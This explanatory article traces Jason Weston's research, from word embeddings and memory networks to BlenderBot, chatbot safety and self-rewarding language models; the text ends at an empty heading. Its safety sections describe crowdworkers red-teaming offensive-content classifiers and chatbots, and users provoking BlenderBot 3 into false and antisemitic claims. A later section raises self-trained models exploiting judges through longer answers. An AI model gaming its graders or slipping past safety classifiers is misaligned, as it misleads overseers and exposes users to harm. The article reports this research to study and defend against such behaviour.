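# Jason Weston's influence through collaborators, students and widely adopted methods

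## Weston and the early collaborators, 2008 to 2017

Jason Weston is a machine-learning researcher in New York who works on language, memory and dialogue. Meta's biography, *Jason Weston*, lists Weston as a research scientist at Facebook, Meta's old name, and a visiting research professor at New York University (NYU). Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) listed the same two posts for a talk that December. Weston's Bluesky profile, *Jason Weston*, adds the title of senior director at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. *Autodata* (2026), a June 2026 paper about AI agents that build training data, lists Weston as last author, also with a FAIR affiliation.

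Weston finished a doctorate in 2000 at Royal Holloway, University of London, and AT&T Research. According to Princeton University's *Putting together the threads of conversational AI*, the advisers were Alex Gammerman, Volodya Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the support vector machine, then a leading classification method. Weston then worked briefly at Biowulf Technologies and a Max Planck institute, before moving to NEC Labs in Princeton from 2003 to 2009 and Google from 2009 to 2014. Weston joined Facebook in February 2014, according to a talk announcement from UCL ELLIS (2015).

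Several ideas from these years have close counterparts in today's chatbots. It is harder to establish whether these counterparts came from the work of Weston and his co-authors, and the answer depends on what certain terms mean.

### Training terms and kinds of evidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large unlabelled collection. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the same network on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with good answers. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and is meant to make the model follow instructions and behave as wanted. It often involves a reward model, which scores responses so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and developers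 use its scores to train the language model. Weston's early work bears on pretraining and network design, and the work on post-training came later.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a method from Weston's group reached other researchers. The first is cited use, where a later system's report cites a paper by the group as the source of a method the system uses. Many papers cite earlier work only to acknowledge that it exists, which does not count as cited use. The second is a job move, since people can take methods with them to a new employer, but a move shows only that a method could have spread. The third is uncited resemblance, where a later system works in a similar way but its report does not cite the earlier work as the source. Resemblance alone is weak evidence because researchers who face the same problem often find the same solution.

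### One network for six tasks

In 2008 most language software worked as a chain of separate programs. One labelled the parts of speech, another used those labels to parse the sentence, and a third used the parse to work out who did what to whom. Errors passed down the chain, and specialists designed each program's input features by hand. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Collobert and Weston replaced the chain with one neural network design, which they applied to six tasks. They considered semantic role labelling the hardest, which in "John ate the apple" means marking "John" as the eater and "the apple" as the thing eaten.

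The first layer of the network is a lookup table that assigns each word a list of numbers, called its vector or embedding. The tasks share this table but have separate later layers. Training consists of repeatedly choosing a task, choosing one of its examples, and adjusting the network slightly.

One of the six tasks needed no human labels. Collobert and Weston took eleven-word windows from Wikipedia, replaced the middle word of each with a random one, and trained the network to score the real window above the fake. For a real window *s*, a fake *s′* and a score *f*, the penalty is max(0, 1 − *f*(*s*) + *f*(*s′*)), which is zero once the real window scores at least 1 higher than the fake. They first trained on this task alone, for about a week on one computer, using 631 million words. In the resulting table of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "France" were Spain and Italy, and those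 of "Xbox" were PlayStation and Dreamcast. They then used the table to start joint training with the labelled tasks.

Most of the improvement on semantic roles came from unlabelled text, although the paper's subtitle mentions multitask learning. With 50-number word vectors, the error rate was 17.33% when the network learned semantic roles alone, 16.57% when it was also trained on part-of-speech labelling, and 14.30% when it was instead trained jointly with the unlabelled Wikipedia task. Adding three more labelled tasks to the Wikipedia task did not help further (14.44%). The best earlier result was 16.36%, from a neural network that Collobert and Weston had published in 2007, and a leading method based on parse trees had an error rate of 16.54%.

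Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) extended the approach in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, and Weston's profile puts the words "Pretrain+SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) beside this later paper. The landmark papers on pretraining support a narrower claim. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, the Google paper that did much to make pretraining followed by fine-tuning standard, cite the 2008 paper as early work in that direction, but add that such work pretrained only the word embeddings. BERT itself pretrained the whole network. Radford and colleagues (2018), who introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, instead cite the 2008 paper for using auxiliary tasks to improve semantic role labelling. They name Dai and Le (2015) and Howard and Ruder (2018) as the closest precedents for pretraining a full network and then fine-tuning it.

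Here two competing laboratories credit Collobert and Weston with having the idea first, rather than citing work they used. That priority is limited, because Collobert and Weston themselves pointed to similar language models by Bengio and Ducharme (2001) and a similar use of unlabelled text by Ando and Zhang (2005). They probably had a more direct influence through word2vec, Google's widely used word-embedding software of 2013. Tomas Mikolov's team, which developed it, compared one of its training objectives to Collobert and Weston's ranking of real text above noise.

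### Facts as vectors

The trick of scoring a true example above a corrupted one also works for facts. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Antoine Bordes was first author of *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Bases*, which Idiap's *Publications of Jason Weston* dates to 2011. Its method gave each entity a vector and each relation a pair of matrices. In 2013 Bordes, Nicolas Usunier, Weston and two others published a much simpler method, TransE, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. TransE represents each relation as a vector too, and is trained to make head + relation ≈ tail for every true fact.

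In a two-dimensional example (real systems use dozens of dimensions or more), Paris is at (1, 3) and "capital of" is (3, −1), so their sum is (4, 2). If France is at (4, 2.1), it is 0.1 away from the sum, and "Paris is the capital of France" scores well. If Japan is at (7, 6), it is 5 away, and "Paris is the capital of Japan" scores badly. Training compares the two distances. With a margin of 1, the penalty is max(0, 1 + 0.1 − 5) = 0, so the vectors don't change. If Japan were only 0.6 away, the penalty would be 0.5, and training would push Japan farther from the sum and pull France closer.

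TransE's simple addition rule handles some relations badly. If "is married to" holds in both directions, then head + relation = tail and tail + relation = head, which forces the relation vector to zero and puts the spouses on the same point. A relation with many correct tails, such as "has city", squeezes all of a country's cities together. Wang and colleagues (2014) built TransH to fix this by projecting entities onto a separate plane for each relation before adding the vector. TransH is a clear case of cited use because Wang and colleagues cite TransE, keep its addition rule and change one part.

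### Memory networks

A table of vectors can hold fixed facts, but the facts in a story change as it goes on. The recurrent networks of 2014 processed a story word by word and compressed it into one internal state, which lost details. In *Memory Networks* (2014), Weston, Chopra and Bordes kept the sentences themselves and trained a network to look them up. Sumit Chopra, like Bordes, was Weston's colleague at Facebook.

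An example from the group's own test set shows the method's three steps. In its three-sentence story, John starts in the playground, then picks up a football, while Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is "Where is the football?"

1. Store. Each sentence goes into the next free memory slot, unchanged.
2. Score. The network turns the question and each stored sentence into vectors by adding up the vectors of their words, then takes the product of the two vectors as a match score. "John picked up the football" should win. The network searches again, this time matching each sentence against the question together with the sentence it has just found. Now "John is in the playground" should win.
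3. Answer. The network scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and both retrieved sentences, and outputs the best, "playground".

Training again used a margin between right and wrong choices. It also needed people, or a simulator, to mark which sentences supported each answer.

The football question comes from bAbI, a set of 20 small tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues generated with a simulated world for *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Each task tests one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a path, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. With 1,000 training questions per task and a pass mark of 95%, the original memory network passed seven tasks. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, passed none, but the comparison was uneven because the LSTM was trained only on the answers, without the marked supporting sentences.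 The group was surprised that the memory network failed on yes/no questions, and traced the failure to a scoring function that could compare only two things at a time. A yes/no question requires matching the question, the fact and the answer together. An extended version passed 16 tasks, but still failed at finding a path and reasoning about positions, even with 10,000 examples.

These are toy problems, with a vocabulary of about 150 words, and Weston and colleagues warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data. Other researchers still used them as a benchmark. Weston's group said bAbI had directly influenced Dynamic Memory Networks, by Kumar and colleagues, and the Neural Reasoner, by Peng and colleagues. Memory networks also scaled beyond toy problems. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015), Bordes, Usunier, Chopra and Weston loaded the knowledge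 base Freebase into memory. After training, they added facts from a second source, Reverb, to test whether the network could use them without retraining.

The need for marked supporting sentences was the main obstacle to wider use. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues removed it in 2015 with *End-to-End Memory Networks*. Their network gives every sentence a weight instead of picking just one. As *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, a softmax function turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and the network outputs the weighted sum of the memory vectors. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because a small change in any score now changes the output smoothly, the network can learn which sentences to weight most from the final answer alone. It can also repeat the lookup several times, adding each result to the question.

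That is a form of attention, and stacked attention is the core of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Weston's profile describes the 2015 memory network as "Multilayer attention+position encode+LLM". The first two parts are fair, since the end-to-end network stacked its lookups and encoded word positions. "LLM" is a stretch, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested it as a language model only on small benchmarks, one of which had about a million words of training text. The network also lacked an important feature of the Transformer, which updates a vector for every word at every layer, with each word attending to the others, while a memory network refines only the question's vector.

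Vaswani and colleagues (2017), who introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, cite the end-to-end paper in their background section, describing its model as one that relies on repeated attention and performs well on simple question answering and language modelling. They do not name it as the source of their attention or position encoding. For choices of position encoding they cite Gehring and colleagues (2017), a Facebook translation team that likened its multi-step attention to the "hops" of Sukhbaatar's network, so there is also an indirect link. But attention has another well-known source, the translation work of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), which appeared a month or so before *Memory Networks*. Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented their model partly as an extension of that work. Memory networks therefore seem to be a forerunner of the Transformer rather than its origin.

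### DrQA and retrieval

In 2017 Danqi Chen, Adam Fisch, Weston and Bordes applied the same sequence of lookup and answer to all of English Wikipedia in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*. Their system, DrQA, uses a retriever to compare the words and word pairs in a question with those in every article, giving rare ones more weight, and return five articles. A neural reader then selects the span of text in those articles most likely to be the answer. On a standard set of questions, the reader found the exact answer about 70% of the time when it was given the right paragraph. The figure fell below 30% when DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia first, so finding the right text had become the bottleneck.

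Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now a common way to connect chatbots to documents, also retrieves text first, but a language model then writes an answer instead of copying out a span, and part of the retrieval is learned. Lewis and colleagues (2020), who named RAG, cite DrQA as earlier evidence that retrieval helps with open-domain questions, and they compare their document index to a memory network. They also used DrQA's copy of Wikipedia in one experiment. Their retriever came from Karpukhin and colleagues (2020), who included Chen and cleaned their Wikipedia text with DrQA's code.

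This is the best supported of the three lineages, with evidence from citations, reused tools and shared researchers. It is also the most concentrated in one company, since RAG was largely a Facebook project. Meta's list of papers confirms that Ethan Perez and Douwe Kiela, who co-wrote the RAG paper, had already published with Weston in 2019. DrQA is therefore stronger evidence of Weston's influence within Facebook than of his influence on its rivals.

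### Colleagues more than students

Neither Bordes nor Chopra was Weston's doctoral student. Patrick Gallinari and Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the 2011 paper with Collobert, supervised Bordes's doctorate in Paris. Yann LeCun supervised Chopra's at NYU. When the end-to-end paper appeared, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar was a student of Rob Fergus of NYU, who co-wrote it. Chen was a doctoral student of Christopher Manning at Stanford.

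Bordes stayed at Facebook for years, helped run FAIR, and was still writing with Weston in 2020, by then on chatbots that discuss images. In 2023 Bordes left for Helsing, a European defence company. Chopra went to Imagen Technologies, a medical-imaging start-up, and later to NYU's medical school, to work on machine learning for radiology. None of these moves took memory networks to a rival developer of language models. Sukhbaatar joined FAIR after the doctorate and co-wrote *Autodata* with Weston eleven years after the end-to-end paper, according to the reference list of *VADE* (2026).

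## Chatbots and chatbot safety, 2018 to 2022

DrQA answered one question at a time. From 2018, Weston's group at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) tried to use the same kind of lookup in open-ended conversation. Emily Dinan, Stephen Roller, Kurt Shuster and Jing Xu led most of this work, judging by the order of authors on the papers. The first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, and the last author, who was often Weston, has usually supervised it.

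*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) described the group's first large data set for this purpose. Dinan, Roller and Shuster shared first authorship. Each of the 22,000 conversations in the data set paired a curious learner with an "expert" who could search Wikipedia during the chat. The roughly 1,000 topics ranged from armadillos to lifeguards, according to *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a survey by the same group. A model trained to take the expert's place combined a Transformer with a memory of retrieved sentences, and it did better than systems without such a memory.

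### BlenderBot and the comparison with Meena

By 2020, researchers usually improved chatbots by making them bigger. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) thought that the choice of fine-tuning data mattered as well as size. They built BlenderBot in sizes of 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They pretrained it on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, then fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of conversations written by paid online workers. One set taught it to keep up a personality, another to show empathy, and a third, *Wizard of Wikipedia*, to use knowledge. A fourth, Blended Skill Talk, combined all three skills in one conversation.

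"Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot" (2020) found that the length of a chatbot's replies strongly affected human ratings. The chatbot seemed bored when its replies were short, and seemed to ignore the other person when they were very long. Requiring a minimum reply length greatly improved the ratings.

Judges compared BlenderBot with its main rival, Google's Meena, by reading one conversation with each bot and choosing which they would rather talk to at length. They preferred the best version of BlenderBot 75% to 25%, and found it more human 65% to 35%. The chats were short and had no set topic, and Roller and colleagues warned that such results depend heavily on the instructions and the length of the conversation. BlenderBot also repeated stock phrases, and persistent questioning exposed the limits of its knowledge.

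Facebook released BlenderBot's weights and code, but Google didn't release Meena, so of the two, other researchers could build only on BlenderBot. For *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022), a Stanford team compressed the middle-sized BlenderBot from 24 decoder layers to 9 to make it faster, and used it in a social chatbot. The team stopped BlenderBot's free conversation after five turns because the quality fell so quickly. Huawei's *PanGu-Bot* (2022) also cites the BlenderBot paper, but the citation alone doesn't show that Huawei used the work.

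### Build it, break it, fix it

A chatbot trained on Reddit conversations learns the insults in them. Users can also deliberately make a chatbot offensive, which led Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016. The obvious defence is a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tested how well such a classifier would hold up against people trying to fool it. They took the name and the idea from a contest in writing secure software, which other researchers had already adapted to language processing.

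The researchers began with a BERT classifier trained on insults from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid workers then tried to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would not be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online." A worker could earn five points per session, with two tries for each point. After collecting 1,000 offensive messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had the workers try to fool the new version.

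Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, then 2.56 and 1.6 against the retrained classifiers. Nearly all of the added difficulty came from retraining. Workers also had to fool the original classifier from the second round on, but it caught a message that the newer one missed in under 1% of attempts.

Of 100 sampled messages that people wrote with no classifier to beat, 13 contained profanity, compared with none of 100 first-round attacks. The attacks relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

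To check that the attacks themselves mattered, and not just the extra data, the researchers trained a control classifier on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a classifier catches more offensive messages and falls when it raises more false alarms.

| Test set | Original classifier | Control | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
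| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score of zero is not meaningful, because the set was built only from attacks that had fooled it. Each of the other two classifiers did best on the kind of message it had trained on, as expected. Still, the control scored only 13.7 on the third round's attacks, so training on ordinary examples did little to prepare it for deliberate attacks. Retraining also raised the share of false alarms among all alarms on Wikipedia comments from about 15% to 29%.

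In a fourth round the workers continued an existing conversation, and their average score rose again to 2.89. A sentence that is harmless by itself can be cruel in context. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult only as a reply to someone who has just said they love to read. A classifier given the earlier conversation, separated from the new message, scored 66.4 on these attacks, compared with 59.0 for one given only the message.

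### Attacking the chatbot itself

These attacks were all messages that people wrote. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), with Dinan as last author, turned to what the bots wrote. Workers chatted with a bot, tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, and marked each reply as safe or not. The researchers collected 5,784 of these conversations as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

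They then compared several ways to make the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot safer:

- A separate classifier checks both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either looks unsafe, the bot changes the subject: "How about we talk about Cheetos?"
- A topic classifier does the same when the conversation turns to politics, religion, drugs, medical advice or sex.
- "Baked-in" safety needs no classifier once the bot is in use. Before training, the researchers replace the reply in each offensive example with a change of subject, and the model learns to behave that way itself.
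- Data cleaning removes offensive examples before training. Its weakness is that the bot never learns how to answer abuse, and may simply repeat it.
- A word list blocks banned words. This barely helped, because a reply can be offensive without containing any of them.

In the main safety test, each version of the bot replied to 180 hostile conversations, and three people judged each reply. To measure engagement, judges compared ordinary chats with each version against chats with plain BlenderBot.

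| Version | Safe replies under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Topic classifier only | 73.3% | 37% |
| 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% |
| Baked-in safety (safest version) | 78.3% | 49% |
| Newer classifier, without the bot attacks | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on the bot attacks | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

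Xu and colleagues recognized that safety could make a bot less engaging, since one that answers everything with "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but boring. Still, they thought a bot could be both engaging and inoffensive. In the table, only the topic classifier's loss in engagingness is statistically significant. A baked-in bot that offered a bland apology instead of changing the subject also lost, 40% to 60%. The other safety methods seemed to reduce engagingness hardly at all.

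That result is weaker than it looks, because the best classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in the ordinary chats, so the judges hardly ever saw it happen. The test shows that the classifier rarely interrupts normal conversation, but it does not show how people feel when a bot refuses to discuss their religion. The engagement figures are also noisy. Adding the newer safety classifier to the topic classifier raised the preference from 37% to 50%, although the bot changed the subject just as often, and the researchers could not explain why.

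The 94.4% is probably also too high, because the test conversations came from the same collection effort as the classifier's training data. Some attacks still got through. When asked about its least favourite country, the protected bot said that it lived in the US and hated it there. All the judges of offensiveness were English speakers in the US, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that a majority view could miss what offends a minority.

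At least one rival laboratory, DeepMind, used the attack data. For *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues there trained their detector of offensive replies on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set and had a language model, rather than paid workers, write the attacks. The early work was a precursor to today's testing for offensive language, but adversarial testing now also covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, and relies much more on automation.

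### BlenderBot 3 in public

In 2021, BlenderBot 2 added web search and a long-term memory, and used baked-in safety. For the third version, the group went back to a separate classifier, which its tests had found safer, and trained it on data from both safety projects. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) based the largest version on OPT-175B, Meta's openly documented language model with 175 billion parameters.

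The project's main purpose was to learn from the public. Paid workers are expensive, and they talk about what researchers ask them to. So in August 2022 Meta put the bot on a website for adults in the US. Users could mark a reply with a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason and sometimes explain what the bot should have said. If users agreed, Meta could also release their conversations to other researchers.

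Two experiments prepared for this. In one, paid workers gave an older bot several kinds of feedback and rated 33.2% of its replies as good. Training on written comments raised that to 37.0%. It reached 47.0% when the workers also identified the step that had failed, such as a bad search query, and the bot was trained on this together with simple good/bad marks. The other experiment dealt with "trolls" who give false feedback on purpose. When half the users were trolls, a safety classifier trained in the normal way had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when there were no trolls. Judging each user's whole record as well as each message cut the 31% to 12%.

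Within days of the start of BlenderBot 3's public trial, users got it to claim that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", as Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Bloomberg News (2022) compared it to Tay, a chatbot that had apparently picked up racist remarks from Twitter users. The comparison is only partly fair, because Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches, not while people were talking to it, so users had not yet taught it anything lasting. Its web searches may explain some of the political errors, since it tended to copy from results that could be out of date. The classifier was a poor defence against false claims about an election, because it looked for offensive language and such claims may contain none.

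Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August in an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She said the offensive replies were painful to see but defended public demos as necessary for building robust systems. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was more critical, telling CNN Business in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* that such systems "just don't understand the world that they're talking about."

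Meta's figure of 0.11% was almost certainly too low, because most users never flag anything. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later paid people to review the conversations, who found that 0.6% of the bot's replies in normal conversations were inappropriate, compared with 2.4% in hostile ones. About 30% of participants had been hostile or sent toxic messages.

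The trial produced the intended data, and Meta released 353,000 conversations with 155,000 pieces of feedback. The group used them to train BlenderBot 3x with the CRINGE loss, which makes bad replies less likely. Reviewers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The results came out in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT became public.

### Where Dinan, Shuster and Roller went next

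Dinan moved from chatbots to Meta's general language models. The csauthors.net bibliography *Emily Dinan* includes *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the report on what was then Meta's main open model. Dinan is therefore a direct link between the safety work and Llama, but the report's very long author list does not show what Dinan contributed. The bibliography also includes a 2024 paper by Dinan, Shuster, Weston and others on turning feedback about bad replies into good training examples.

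Shuster co-wrote the OPT paper, on large general models, before BlenderBot 3 appeared, according to the publication index dblp. Shuster also co-wrote the paper on the CRINGE loss. An undated Underline profile, *Kurt Shuster*, lists Shuster as a research engineer at FAIR.

Of the three, only Roller has a profile that lists other companies. His Hugging Face page, *Stephen Roller*, lists Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. One of Character.AI's founders, Daniel De Freitas, had led the work on Meena, the main rival to BlenderBot, on which Roller was first author. Roller joined Character.AI with plainly relevant experience in personas and engaging conversation, but the profile doesn't show that the company used any of BlenderBot's methods.

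## From learning what not to say to self-rewarding models, 2022 to 2024

BlenderBot 3x learned partly from examples of bad replies. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), by Adolphs, Gao, Jing Xu, Shuster, Weston and colleagues, introduced the method, which needed a separate classifier to identify the bad replies. Within two years, the group had a language model grading its own responses.

### Learning from bad examples

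A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in a good example. Bad examples are harder to use, because the label "offensive" doesn't specify what the model should have written instead. Unlikelihood training, an earlier method from Weston's group, lowered the probability of the bad tokens. This raises the probability of other tokens, which may include rare or nonsensical ones.

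For each token in a bad reply, the CRINGE loss samples an alternative from the model's other highest-scoring tokens and trains the model to prefer it. The penalty is log(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), where *b* is the bad token's score and *a* is the alternative's. If the bad token scores 3 and the alternative 2, the penalty is about 1.31. If training lowers the bad token's score to 0, the penalty falls to 0.13. This resembles a smooth version of the penalty that Collobert and Weston used in 2008 to rank real text above corrupted text.

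Adolphs and colleagues also ran the method in a loop. After the first round of training, the model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the model trained again on the larger set. They tested a small BlenderBot on toxic comments from Wikipedia. Without this extra training, the bot gave safe replies 59.4% of the time. When one comment hoped that some people would die, the bot answered that it would like to "see them go out with a bang". Unlikelihood training raised the share of safe replies to 86.7%, one round of CRINGE to 94.5%, and the full loop to 99.9%.

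The last figure is inflated because the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test. CRINGE still came out ahead in a check with an unrelated toxicity detector. One round of CRINGE did no better than DIRECTOR (95.2%), one of the group's earlier methods, which builds a classifier into the network. CRINGE's lead on safety therefore came from the repeated rounds.

### Preference pairs and DPO

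By 2023 developers collected preference pairs more often than good/bad labels. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with one marked better. RLHF uses these pairs to train a reward model, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly without drifting far from a reference model, usually an earlier, frozen copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the reward model. In the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, the reward for a response equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The prompt term cancels when developers compare two responses to the same prompt, so they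 can train the language model directly on the pairs.

Write *w* for that log-ratio for the better response and *l* for the worse one. The DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(*w* − *l*)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to the reference.

In an example with β = 0.1, the model and the reference start out identical, so *w* and *l* are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training brings *w* to +2 and *l* to −1, the better response becomes about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the worse one about 0.37 times. The loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. Training makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

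The loss depends only on the gap between *w* and *l*. If *w* were −1 and *l* were −4, the loss would again be 0.554, even though the better response would have become less probable. Weston's group encountered this problem in 2024.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted CRINGE to preference pairs. Their Pairwise Cringe Loss fades out once the better response is much more probable than the worse one, so training concentrates on the close cases. They also kept CRINGE's iterative training loop. After training on human preferences, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt, a fixed external reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Xu and colleagues then ran the same loop with DPO, which they called Iterative DPO.

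They compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and had another language model judge its responses against those of an older OpenAI model. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, won 48.5% of comparisons, DPO 50.2% and Iterative DPO 53.6%. Pairwise Cringe, the paper's main proposal, won 52.0% after one round and 54.7% after two. It finished about one point ahead of Iterative DPO, a by-product of the paper, but Iterative DPO lasted, and the group's best-known papers of 2024 used DPO and dropped the Cringe loss.

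### A model that grades itself

The reward model in Xu's loop stayed fixed as the language model improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues considered this a bottleneck, along with the limits of human preference data. In their method, one model both writes and grades the responses, so the grading can improve too.

Most of the parts already existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had replaced human labels of harmfulness with AI feedback, while still using human labels for helpfulness. Their model compared pairs of responses according to a short list of written principles. Its choices trained a separate preference model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also cite Xu's 2020 paper, from Weston's group, for the view that evasive replies can be a virtue, but they treat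 evasiveness as a problem and train their assistant to explain its objections.

The grading method came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of using a language model as a judge. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The method has since spread well beyond Weston's group, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes it as a practical approach to both evaluation and preference training.

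Repeated rounds of preference training weren't new either. Yuan and colleagues credit several schemes from 2023, including those of Gulcehre and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues. In slides for a conference talk, they present their method as combining two earlier successes, both the repeated RLHF used by Anthropic and for Llama 2 and the use of GPT-4 as a judge. Their contribution was to use the model being trained as the judge, so that the judge also changed from round to round.

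The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Both sets come from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people also ranked the answers. A model wrote the example grades, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as people had.
2. Have a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, write new prompts that resemble the originals.
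3. Have the model in training write four responses to each prompt.
4. Have the same model grade each response three times, and average the scores. The judge prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
5. Keep the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. If all the scores are equal, discard the prompt.
6. Train on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the new model.

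Suppose response A gets grades of 4, 4 and 5, B gets 3, 4 and 3, C gets 2, 3 and 2, and D gets 4, 3 and 4. The averages are 4.33, 3.33, 2.33 and 3.67, so A, the highest, and C, the lowest, become the pair. The first pass through the real loop produced 3,964 pairs, and the second produced 6,942.

Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first is only the fine-tuning in step 1. The model trained on its own grades twice.

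| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

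In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The third iteration scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one of two listed versions of GPT-4, and probably used far less human data than they did.

Self-rewarding improved the model's judging only slightly. Before it was trained on any grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples, which the researchers had filtered with human rankings, raised that to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added three points. Those rounds contained no new grading examples, so the model seems to have improved as a judge by getting better at following instructions generally. The wording of the judge prompt mattered much more than the self-rewarding rounds. With a different five-point prompt from earlier work, the same starting model agreed with human rankings only 26.6%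 of the time.

The growth in response length makes the win rates harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues had padded answers by repeating their lists in different words, and GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, but the trick was crude, and a model trained against a judge may learn subtler ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain part of the gain. They also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and their preferences matched GPT-4's. This is some reassurance, though the test was small and they were judging their own work. *AIPO* (2024), from another group, found that its own iterative training also improved performance while the model increasingly exploited length.

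Zheng and colleagues had also worried that model judges favour their own writing, although they had too little data to be sure. That bias should matter less here, since the model only compares its own responses with each other.

Scores for maths, code and reasoning rose only slightly, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell. Yuan and colleagues blamed the Open Assistant prompts, which contain little reasoning, and thought that training mainly helped the model use what it already knew. Another likely cause is that the model judged its own answers and couldn't reliably tell right ones from wrong ones. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of maths answers, it accepted a wrong one in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself.

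Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation and called their results preliminary. They suggested that a model could also grade its responses for safety, and might catch harder cases as its judgment improved. But a model with a blind spot in its judgment could also pass it on to the next round of training, and the loop includes no new human judgment to correct it.

### Correct answers instead of grades

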